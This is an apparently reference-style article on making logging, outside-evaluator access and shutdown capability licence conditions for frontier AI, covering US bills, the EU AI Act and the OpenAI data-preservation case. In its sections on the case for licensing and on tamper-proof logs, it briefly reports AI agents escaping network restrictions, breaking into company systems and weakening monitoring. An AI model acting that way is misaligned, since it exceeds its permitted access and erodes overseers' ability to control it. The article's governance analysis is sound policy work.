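# Mandatory monitoring as a licence condition for frontier AI systems

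## Licences, conditions and the law on frontier AI in 2026

Under mandatory monitoring as a licence condition, a government lets a business operate only while it accepts continuing observation. Such conditions require fishing boats to carry satellite trackers, nuclear plants to house inspectors, and lorries to keep electronic logs of their drivers' hours. In 2026 lawmakers, AI companies and campaigners were arguing over how much control governments should have over frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. Several bills define these as models trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

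### What a licence is

A licence is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. A taxi driver who picks up a fare without a licence commits an offence, however well they drive, and the authority that grants the licence can take it away. If an AI model required a deployment licence, nobody could lawfully offer or use the model without one, and a regulator could suspend or revoke the licence.

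A licence requires an official to decide in advance whether a business may go ahead. Lighter duties that don't require this decision are often confused with licensing. Under a registration duty, a business informs the state that it exists. Anyone opening a café in England, for example, must register with the local council, which cannot refuse. A reporting duty begins with an event, as when a doctor who diagnoses measles must notify the health authorities. An audit duty requires an outsider to check what a company has said about itself, as accountants do each year for firms on the stock exchange. Pre-release testing takes place before sale but need not require permission. An American toy maker must send a children's toy to an accredited laboratory for testing, then certifies the toy itself and ships it.

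A licence condition is a duty the holder must keep meeting for the licence to stay valid. Three are at issue for AI. Logging means keeping time-stamped records of what a model or agent was asked, what it produced and what it did. Evaluator access gives an outside examiner the right to test a model and to access the records, staff and systems behind it. Shutdown capability, or a kill switch, is the technical means to slow, suspend or stop a model or its agents.

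The licence holder could be the developer, which trains the model and controls its weights (the numbers that make it work), or the agent operator, which runs AI agents, often on a model that someone else built. AI agents are software that carries out multi-step tasks with little human intervention. A hospital with a scheduling agent can record what the agent did to its calendar and cut off its permissions, but it cannot inspect the underlying model. The developer can withdraw the model from its own servers but may never see the calendar. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, recommends dividing responsibility by each party's actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications. That seems the only workable rule for monitoring conditions, because neither party can log what it cannot see.

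### Searches, warrants and bargains

Most of the relevant case law is American, and much of it starts from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. Officials conduct a search when they physically intrude on someone's property to get information, or when they look into something a person reasonably expects to keep private. For example, an officer searches a shop by opening its filing cabinet, but not by reading its sign. The amendment also protects businesses, though less than it protects private homes.

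A warrant is a judge's advance permission for a search. The judge must see good grounds for it, and the warrant must name the place to be searched and the things sought. Its purpose is to leave the decision with someone other than the official who wants to search.

A state can gain access to a company's records by direct command or through a licence condition. Under a direct command, it orders the company to open its records and punishes refusal. Under a condition, the company must open them only if it wants to do the licensed business. Courts have often been more lenient towards conditions because the company has a choice, at least on paper. They do set limits, because a government that licensed enough activities could otherwise make people give up any right the constitution forbids it to take. The choice also becomes less real as the licence becomes more valuable, and a frontier developer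 that lost its right to deploy would have very little business left.

### Where existing law stands

None of the United States, the European Union, China, South Korea and the United Kingdom now requires a deployment licence specifically for frontier models, though China comes closest to doing so.

The UK has no frontier AI statute, and its AI Security Institute tests models by voluntary agreement with the companies. At the federal level in the US, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 also set up a voluntary framework, for national security assessments. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment.

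Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers above a computing threshold to assess and reduce risks and report the results to the government. Under the EU's AI Act, which goes further, developers of the most capable models must notify the European Commission, evaluate the models and report serious incidents. The Commission does not approve models beforehand, but it can restrict or recall them afterwards.

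Since 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and file with its internet regulator before offering the public a generative AI service able to shape public opinion. In practice the filing works much like an approval, because a company cannot launch without completing it. However, the requirement is triggered by public influence, so it does not cover a highly capable model that a firm uses only in-house.

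In June 2026 the US Commerce Department demanded export licences for two Anthropic models. This was de facto licensing, in which a government controls releases through powers created for another purpose. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026, and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements on the indicator covering permission constraints and deployment control.

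### The plans before Congress

American bills propose requirements that fall between disclosure and a licence. The most developed House plan is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead its six sponsors, three from each party. The bill grew out of their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors narrowed the override and sharpened the auditing provisions. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill.

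According to the summary carried by Capitol Releases, the bill would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, let independent auditors check them, and notify a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, of any critical safety incident. Such incidents include theft of model weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The Under Secretary would also receive developers' registrations and license the auditors. The bill would therefore require a licence for auditors but not for developers, who could release a model once they had registered.

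The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and others on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending there. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven bills that did get out of committee had reached the House floor by 17 September.

OpenAI's blueprint, published in June, belongs a little higher on the scale. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reads it as requiring a pre-release test but not letting the government block deployment over the result. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would add emergency shutdown orders. S. 2938, a Senate bill from 2025, would bar developers from releasing systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

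The Senate draft reported in September comes closer to licensing. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it. No text was public, and Reuters learned the terms from unnamed aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that developers would owe a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, the company could fight that decision in federal court, and states could no longer enforce their own laws on some of these risks. A later Reuters report, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions.

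Under the draft as described, a developer may release a model unless the government acts to block it. A licence would instead require the developer to apply for and obtain approval first, so official delay would hold up the release rather than allow it to go ahead.

The negotiators could not agree on who would run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted the national laboratories to do it. The talks had stopped by 29 September. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The delay matters because people on Capitol Hill had described this bill as the only one with a chance before 2027, as *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum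 on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported. Members have since begun previewing what the next Congress will do, with AI bills still in committee, according to *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (Newsweek, 2026). Bills that have not passed by the time the new Congress convenes in January lapse and must be reintroduced.

The proposal closest to true licensing is the five-step plan that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, posted in September. Gold reports that it calls for certification of new models and a new federal agency. Senator Bernie Sanders goes further than licensing, with a plan to ban superintelligence and pause AI development altogether.

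### The case for licensing

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and have the power to revoke licences. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts that year with the present, when the federal government worries about overregulation and has opposed state efforts to regulate frontier AI.

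The argument that has lasted best concerns harm that nobody can undo. A fine after the event suits a company that overcharges its customers. It does little once a model has helped someone make a pathogen, or once copies of its weights are on thousands of private machines. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, hold that control over an irreversible decision is meaningful only if somebody can prevent or constrain it beforehand. (Their immediate request is much more modest: they ask laboratories to publish who holds the power to stop, and leave contracts and law for later.)

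A related argument is that developers have information outsiders lack. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got round network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and found three similar incidents, and later a fourth. The evidence was in company records, and outsiders learned of it when the companies chose to investigate and disclose what they found. This is a good argument for compulsory access to records but a weaker one for compulsory logging, because both companies already had the records and had not understood or searched them.

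Voluntary contracts have limits. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI committed to the same first step. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that such evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. A company also cannot bind its rivals, so one that pauses alone may lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. A licence is one of the few instruments that would put the same duty on every competitor in a market.

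### The case against

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, argued in 2023 that large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction to win rules that would hurt open-source competitors. Thresholds partly answer this objection, because a licence requirement that begins at 10^26 operations exempts almost every start-up. An earlier Senate plan also covered only the very largest and most advanced models (Office of Sen. Jack Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). Monitoring conditions would still be a problem for developers that publish their weights for download, because they cannot log what others do with the models or switch off the copies. A strict kill-switch condition would therefore amount to a ban on open release at the frontier.

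Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, argued in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that controls on who may have powerful models concentrate power in governments and a few companies. An official who can revoke a licence can also threaten to revoke it for reasons unrelated to safety. Court review, as in the Senate draft, reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because a company may give in to the threat long before a judge rules.

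Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), doubted that US agencies had the technical expertise a licensing scheme would need. Regulators are also slow. Even the FRONTIER Act, which licenses no models, allows 180 days for each of three sets of rules, and developers release new models faster than that. These are strong objections to a licence that requires a full review of every model, but much weaker ones to a licence that the regulator grants quickly and polices through its conditions.

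In June 2023 executives of more than 150 European companies warned in an open letter that the EU's AI Act could drive innovative firms abroad. The threat of relocation is weaker against a deployment licence, because the licence applies to the market where a company sells. A laboratory that moved overseas would still need permission to serve American customers. The more serious gap is foreign models that anyone can download, which a national regulator cannot control.

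### An industry body on the FINRA model

Self-regulation with legal force falls between a government licence and voluntary promises. The usual model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private non-profit body that oversees American stockbrokers. Firms that deal with the public must generally belong to it and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules, inspects members, demands their records, and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals. In an AI version, membership would serve as the licence, and its terms would include logging, evaluator access and shutdown capability. The body could pay market salaries and change a technical standard without waiting for Congress.

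The comparison with FINRA is weakest on the number of members. FINRA has some three thousand member firms, so no single firm can cut off its funding or dictate its rules. Rozen names only three American companies with the most advanced models: Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A regulator that relied on three members for its budget and expertise would find it hard to expel any of them.

Expulsion also raises a legal problem. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA, the private body that oversees US brokers, from expelling a broker before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that a private body probably cannot exercise that much government power without supervision. An AI body would face the same constraint in urgent cases, where revoking a membership would matter most.

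Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, accepts a role for private assurers but argues that the government must do the early checking because no independent assurance market exists yet. Officials could then gradually hand the work to government-approved private firms. The government would keep the power to step in when those firms fail, and the group says that "[n]o arrangement of private assurers can ever substitute for that authority."

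## Compulsory logging by developers and agent operators

A regulator, whether a government agency or an industry body, can enforce very little of a licence without records of what the models did. The other two conditions also depend on logs, because an evaluator needs them to examine and an official deciding whether to shut down an agent needs to know what it has been doing.

### What a log contains and who can see it

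An agent works in steps. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent has to reorder printer paper. The retailer's software sends the model a prompt with the task and the current stock. The model outputs a tool call, which is a request to use outside software, here the ordering system. The ordering system checks that the agent has permission to spend the money, places the order and returns a confirmation. The retailer's software includes the confirmation in the next prompt, which starts another step.

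A useful log entry for that step would include the time, the prompt, the output, the exact tool call (including whether it specified 500 boxes or 50) and the result. It would also record the permission the agent used, so that an investigator can tell whether the agent exceeded its authority or somebody gave it too much. The entry needs to identify the agent, whoever started it, and the model version, because an update can introduce or remove a fault.

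No single company sees all of this. When the developer hosts the model and the retailer runs the agent, each company sees roughly the following.

| Part of the record | Developer | Agent operator |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Exact model version and safety-filter alerts | Yes | Only what the developer shares |
| Similar misuse by many customers | Yes | No |
| Who started the run and who approved each action | Only if the operator passes it on | Yes |
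| Permissions and passwords the agent used | Rarely | Yes |
| What the tool really did | Only what goes back into the prompt | Yes |

If the ordering system stalls and retries twice, the retailer may receive 1,500 boxes while the developer's log shows only one request for 500. The retailer, in turn, cannot know that forty other customers had the same problem that morning after a model update. A licence should therefore require the developer to log model versions, safety alerts and traffic through its servers, and the operator to log permissions, approvals and the actions of tools. Both see the prompts and outputs, so only one of them needs to keep the full text.

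### Following an agent between companies

The retailer's agent may place its order with a supplier's sales agent, which books a lorry through a haulier's agent. Each company numbers its records in its own way. If the wrong goods arrive, an investigator has three logs and no sure way to tell which entries belong together. Matching them by time won't work at scale, since a company that runs a million agents a day, each taking 200 steps, produces more than 2,300 entries a second.

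The remedy is a shared identifier, like a parcel's tracking number. The first agent creates a random number for the job and attaches it to every request, and every other agent copies it into its own log and passes it on. Engineers already follow individual requests through large websites this way. Each agent also needs a lasting identifier linked to a responsible company. Because anyone can copy an identifier, the agent should sign its requests with a secret cryptographic key, which lets the recipient check who sent them.

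In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI, which recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to an accountable person or department. But a voluntary framework can't ensure that agents are traceable across companies, because if one firm doesn't pass on an identifier, the firms after it can't trace the agent. This is one of the better reasons to make identifiers a licence condition.

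Identifiers also make surveillance easier. Someone with access to every company's logs could use a permanent number to reconstruct a customer's dealings across all of them. Using a new number for each job reduces this danger if the register linking agents to their operators stays separate from the logs.

### Making tampering detectable

A company under investigation has an obvious motive to edit its own records. The standard defence uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any record into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the record produces a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software calculates each new fingerprint from the latest record together with the fingerprint before it:

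*fingerprint(n) = H(record(n), fingerprint(n − 1))*

Altering record 57 changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches record 58, and so on to the end of the chain. The company could still recalculate every fingerprint from 57 onwards, so it regularly sends the latest one to the regulator or another outsider, for example every hour. The outsider learns nothing about the contents but can later detect that somebody rewrote the records.

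If the chain covers only fingerprints and the text is stored elsewhere, a company can erase a customer's conversation when privacy law requires it, and the chain will remain valid.

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, so the agent should have no control over its own log. The software that passes requests between the agent and its tools should write the entries. This precaution matters more now that OpenAI has disclosed cases of agents weakening the company's monitoring. A regulator can also compare the number of requests in the operator's log and the developer's. If the operator leaves one out, that request will still be in the developer's log, and the counts will differ.

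### The EU's logging rules

The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems, but not for frontier models as such. The high-risk categories include sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, which Annex I covers. The logging rules therefore apply to even a simple program that sorts job applications, but a frontier model sold as a general assistant is not covered just because it is powerful.

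Article 12 deals with what a system must be able to record. According to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- the provider's monitoring of the system after sale;
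- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. aai-institute's *Record Keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record for all other systems. A tool call or a permission would probably count as a relevant event, but a company that wanted to record less could argue otherwise.

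Article 19 covers providers, which develop a system and then sell it or put it into service under their own name. They must keep the system's automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to its purpose, and for at least six months (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use a system (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can override them. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

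The wording about control leaves a gap for agents. A recruiter that builds an application-sorting agent under its own name on somebody else's model is the provider. The model's developer is a supplier, and Article 19 doesn't require suppliers to keep logs. But Article 25(4), as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the two to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give. The recruiter could use that agreement to secure the developer's logs, if it asks for them and has the bargaining power.

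None of these duties applies yet. The amending regulation postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by the relevant new date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

*Article 21*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires an authority that wants a provider's logs to make a "reasoned request". The 2026 regulation also lets the European Commission's AI Office order an operator to retain all the data the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. That power covers most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which would include a frontier developer's own chatbot. It also covers AI built into very large online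 platforms and search engines. The AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act.

The EU has said little about agents specifically. The same regulation lists agentic AI among the emerging technologies that product-testing bodies can apply to assess, but it sets no requirements for what an agent's log must contain. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance, with a template, on how providers should monitor systems after sale. Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, but it doesn't require them to record an agent's decisions.

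Six months seems a reasonable minimum for keeping logs of frontier systems. OpenAI took from May to July 2026 to understand what its agents had done, long enough for logs kept for only 30 days to have been deleted. Keeping everything for years is harder to defend, and European courts have struck down blanket retention of telephone records. A better rule would set a fairly short general period and let the regulator order particular records to be kept longer once it suspects a problem.

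Reading logs should require a stronger reason than storing them. The log holder's software could scan them continuously, its staff could open a record after an alert, and a regulator could demand records for a specified incident, agent or period. Every reading should itself be logged.

### What logging costs

Suppose a company makes a million agent runs a day, each run has 200 steps, and each step adds 2 kilobytes of text, about a page. Its logs would total 400 gigabytes a day and about 73 terabytes over six months. At two US cents per gigabyte per month, storing all of it would cost less than $1,500 a month.

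This estimate assumes that the software stores each piece of text once. Many agents resend the whole history to the model at every step, so a log that copied every full prompt would hold about 40 megabytes per run instead of 400 kilobytes. Six months of logs would then fill more than 7,000 terabytes and cost nearly $150,000 a month to store. A regulator should require enough information to rebuild each prompt and leave companies to avoid the duplication.

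Review costs far more than storage. One run in this example produces some 65,000 words, which would take a person over four hours to read. Reading just one run in a thousand would need more than 500 full-time staff. Another AI model could read everything, but the daily text is around 100 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. At ten cents per million tokens, reading it would cost $10,000 a day, roughly 200 times the cost of storing it in the compact form. Most companies would instead run cheap checks on every step, such as whether the agent used a permission it rarely needs, and carefully read only the runs they flag.

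Companies must also be able to retrieve their logs. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover the relevant AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. Under a licence, the regulator could test this with little effort by picking a run at random and giving the company a day to produce its logs.

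The security and privacy risks of logging are harder to estimate. Agents' logs contain passwords, medical details, business plans and anything else that passes through a prompt, so stealing six months of logs exposes much more than breaking into a single conversation. The software can remove passwords before it writes an entry, but it can't remove everything sensitive without making the log useless to an investigator.

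### When a court made OpenAI keep everything

A copyright lawsuit against OpenAI has already tested compulsory retention on a very large scale. The New York Times and the other publishers suing the company wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. According to Law360's *OpenAI*, the court refused to order wholesale preservation in January 2025 and instead asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted.

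The publishers tried again, and on 13 May a magistrate judge, Ona T. Wang, agreed with them. Her order in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and businesses that use the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API), according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not affect Enterprise or Edu customers, or API customers with zero-retention agreements.

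OpenAI (2025) objected the next day in a letter to the judge, arguing that the order made it disregard legal, contractual, regulatory and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organisations. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. Wang denied OpenAI's request on 16 May but left it free to try again. According to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025), she stressed at a hearing later that month that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public.

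OpenAI then filed a formal objection with the district judge, Sidney Stein. In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), it called the order "sweeping" and "unprecedented" and said that no evidence in the record justified it. Stein rejected the challenge on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright. That inference is weak grounds for keeping everyone's deleted conversations, since people also delete chats about their health and their marriages.

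The duty ended by agreement after about four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, released OpenAI from the general duty as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving outputs for accounts linked to dozens of website domains that the publishers had named. OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can access the stored data.

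Meanwhile, the publishers won an order for a different set of logs, 20 million conversations that OpenAI had sampled at random from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes that these logs predate the preservation order and that OpenAI holds tens of billions like them in the ordinary course of business. OpenAI had to remove identifying details before handing them over. It offered to search for relevant chats instead of producing the whole sample, but Stein rejected the privacy objection and upheld the order in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI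 President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. The lawsuit continued into the autumn, and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* lists filings from September and October.

The case makes it hard to argue that mass retention is technically impossible. It also exposes a risk that a safety regulator might overlook. Once a licence requires a company to keep logs, people suing the company can ask a court for them for reasons unrelated to safety. Limiting what the regulator may do with the records won't stop this. A licensing statute would also have to restrict their use in private lawsuits, and legislators would then have to decide whether somebody injured by an agent could still get the log to prove it.

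### Zero retention, confidential computing and downloaded models

The preservation order did not cover zero-retention customers because OpenAI never stores their prompts or the model's answers, so it had nothing to preserve. A licence condition would go further than the court did by requiring companies to create records. If it made developers store every prompt, it would end a service that law firms and hospitals buy to keep client and patient information confidential.

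The licence condition could let the operator, rather than the developer, hold the text. The developer would keep the time, the model version, the operator's identity and a fingerprint of each exchange. If an investigation began, the operator would produce the text, and the fingerprint would show whether anyone had changed it. A malicious operator would destroy its copy, so failing to produce the text would have to be an offence in itself. The developer would also need to scan for dangerous requests before discarding the text.

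Confidential computing raises a similar problem for the cloud company whose machines run the software. The processor works on data inside a sealed area that even the cloud company can't read. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, reports that Amazon and Microsoft offer this and let customers hold their own encryption keys. She argues that forcing cloud companies to open such data may be an unconstitutional search, and that forcing them to build decryption tools would be compelled speech. She says they could lawfully report objective measures, such as how much computing power a customer used. A logging condition can avoid most of this dispute if it falls on the agent operator, which can read its own data. The logging software would run inside the sealed area, and the processor could certify to an outsider that the approved version was running.

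Models with downloadable weights are the hardest case, because the developer cannot monitor the copies. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that users can remove a model's safety training for a few hundred dollars. A built-in logging feature would probably not survive either. Toh and Jain would keep frontier weights off public download and give vetted organisations access through hosted services or similar agreements, with full identification and logging.

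That would work for future models in countries that adopted it, but it can't recall weights already in circulation. A narrower rule would put the whole logging duty on any business that runs a downloaded frontier model. A hospital with its own copy can log prompts, permissions and tool calls, and could lose its licence if it didn't. Such a rule would catch accidents and carelessness among law-abiding businesses, but it would do little about a criminal running a copy at home, who wouldn't keep logs.

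## Access for outside evaluators and resident examiners

Logs record what a model has done, but not what else it could do or whether its developer would act on a warning. To find that out, a regulator has to send people to examine the model and the company, and what they learn depends on the access the company must give them.

### What each level of access reveals

Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a new model could help somebody make a pathogen. At the lowest level of access, the examiner can only send the model queries, as a customer would. This is enough to test the safeguards, but if the model refuses to answer, the examiner can't tell whether it lacks the capability or the safeguards blocked the answer.

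The developer can give the examiner a version of the model without safeguards by turning off its filters and supplying a copy that it hasn't trained to refuse. The examiner can use this version to learn how much harm the model could do if a user got round the safeguards or a thief removed them. The developer may also share the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, the raw chains of thought of their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

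An examiner with access to the weights and internals can measure activity inside the network while the model answers, or retrain a copy to see whether hidden abilities come back. The examiner can also compare checkpoints, the versions a developer saves during training, to find when a behaviour first appeared.

None of this reveals how the company runs the model. An examiner also needs to see documents and talk to staff, who can explain whether monitoring covers every internal use and what happened after the last alarm. METR had this kind of access at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, including a private version of the company's August risk report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.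 An outsider who could only query the models would have had little basis for that judgement.

At the highest level of access, an examiner works permanently on site and can follow a model through training and hear from employees who would never write to a regulator. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This is a serious objection to any law that admits examiners only shortly before release.

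Agent operators need much lighter treatment. An examiner visiting a hospital with a scheduling agent would want to see the agent's logs and list of permissions, and to talk to whoever approves its actions. The hospital has no weights to show unless it runs its own copy of the model. Occasional visits, some unannounced, would be enough.

### The EU's powers to investigate

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand the technical documents that developers of general-purpose models must keep, plus any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.

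Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. The AI Office can use this power only if the developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

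These powers suit an investigator who already has a question to answer, but they don't place anyone inside the company beforehand to notice that something needs investigating.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, partly fills this gap. Signatories promise to have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models, as well as testing the models themselves. They also promise to give some outside evaluators free access after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. But a signatory can skip the outside tests if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

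### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act covers developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. Each would have to hire a private "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department.

The bill separately requires a yearly audit of whether each developer in a wider group follows its own safety framework. A verifier must also judge whether the framework is good enough, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier's work includes models that the company uses only internally, so it could have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

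The bill's text, as published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, gives verifiers "timely access upon request" to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems, as far as their work reasonably requires. This is weaker than the access to unredacted records "at any time" described in the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, because a verifier has to ask and a reluctant developer can argue about what is timely and what is necessary. The developer may also set reasonable security and confidentiality rules, though the verifier must report any material limit on its access. A developer that broke the access rule could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

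At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary for AI Security at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any faults, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether those fixes were adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would publish a redacted version. The developer could remove trade secrets and some other material, but the Under Secretary and the Attorney General could read the full text. The Under Secretary could also review disputed redactions.

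If the verifier determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours for a possible emergency order. The 72 hours would start at that determination, not at the first suspicion, so a hesitant verifier could investigate for weeks without breaking the rule.

The main pressure on verifiers is that they would lose their own licences if models they had passed turned out not to be safe enough, unless they had identified the fault and the developer had ignored their advice. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to put their doubts in writing. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill makes verifiers immune from claims over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

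### Government testers in two Senate bills

S. 5061, a bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would assign outside evaluation to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American government systems. The NSA would have 21 days' access to a model before its release, but could not veto the release, whatever it found. A developer that refused access would owe at least $100,000 a day.

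S. 2938, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would put the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, in charge of testing. The department could ask for a model's code, training data and weights. A developer that didn't take part could not lawfully deploy its model, and would owe at least $1 million a day if it did.

A company just above the FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold takes in about $4.6 million a day. The minimum penalty in S. 5061 would be roughly 2 per cent of that, which a developer might treat as the price of skipping the test. The minimum in S. 2938 would be over a fifth, and a developer that skipped the test would also be deploying illegally. This makes S. 2938 the closest of these bills to a licence with an access condition.

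Apollo's objection to late testing also applies more strongly to S. 5061. Three weeks may be enough to measure a model's hacking skills, but an examiner who arrives after the model is finished has missed its training and months of internal use.

### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at power plants since 1978. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones. These inspectors and examiners differ from the FRONTIER Act's verifiers in ways that affect independence.

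| | Nuclear resident inspector | OCC bank examiner | FRONTIER Act verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | NRC | OCC | Private organisation |
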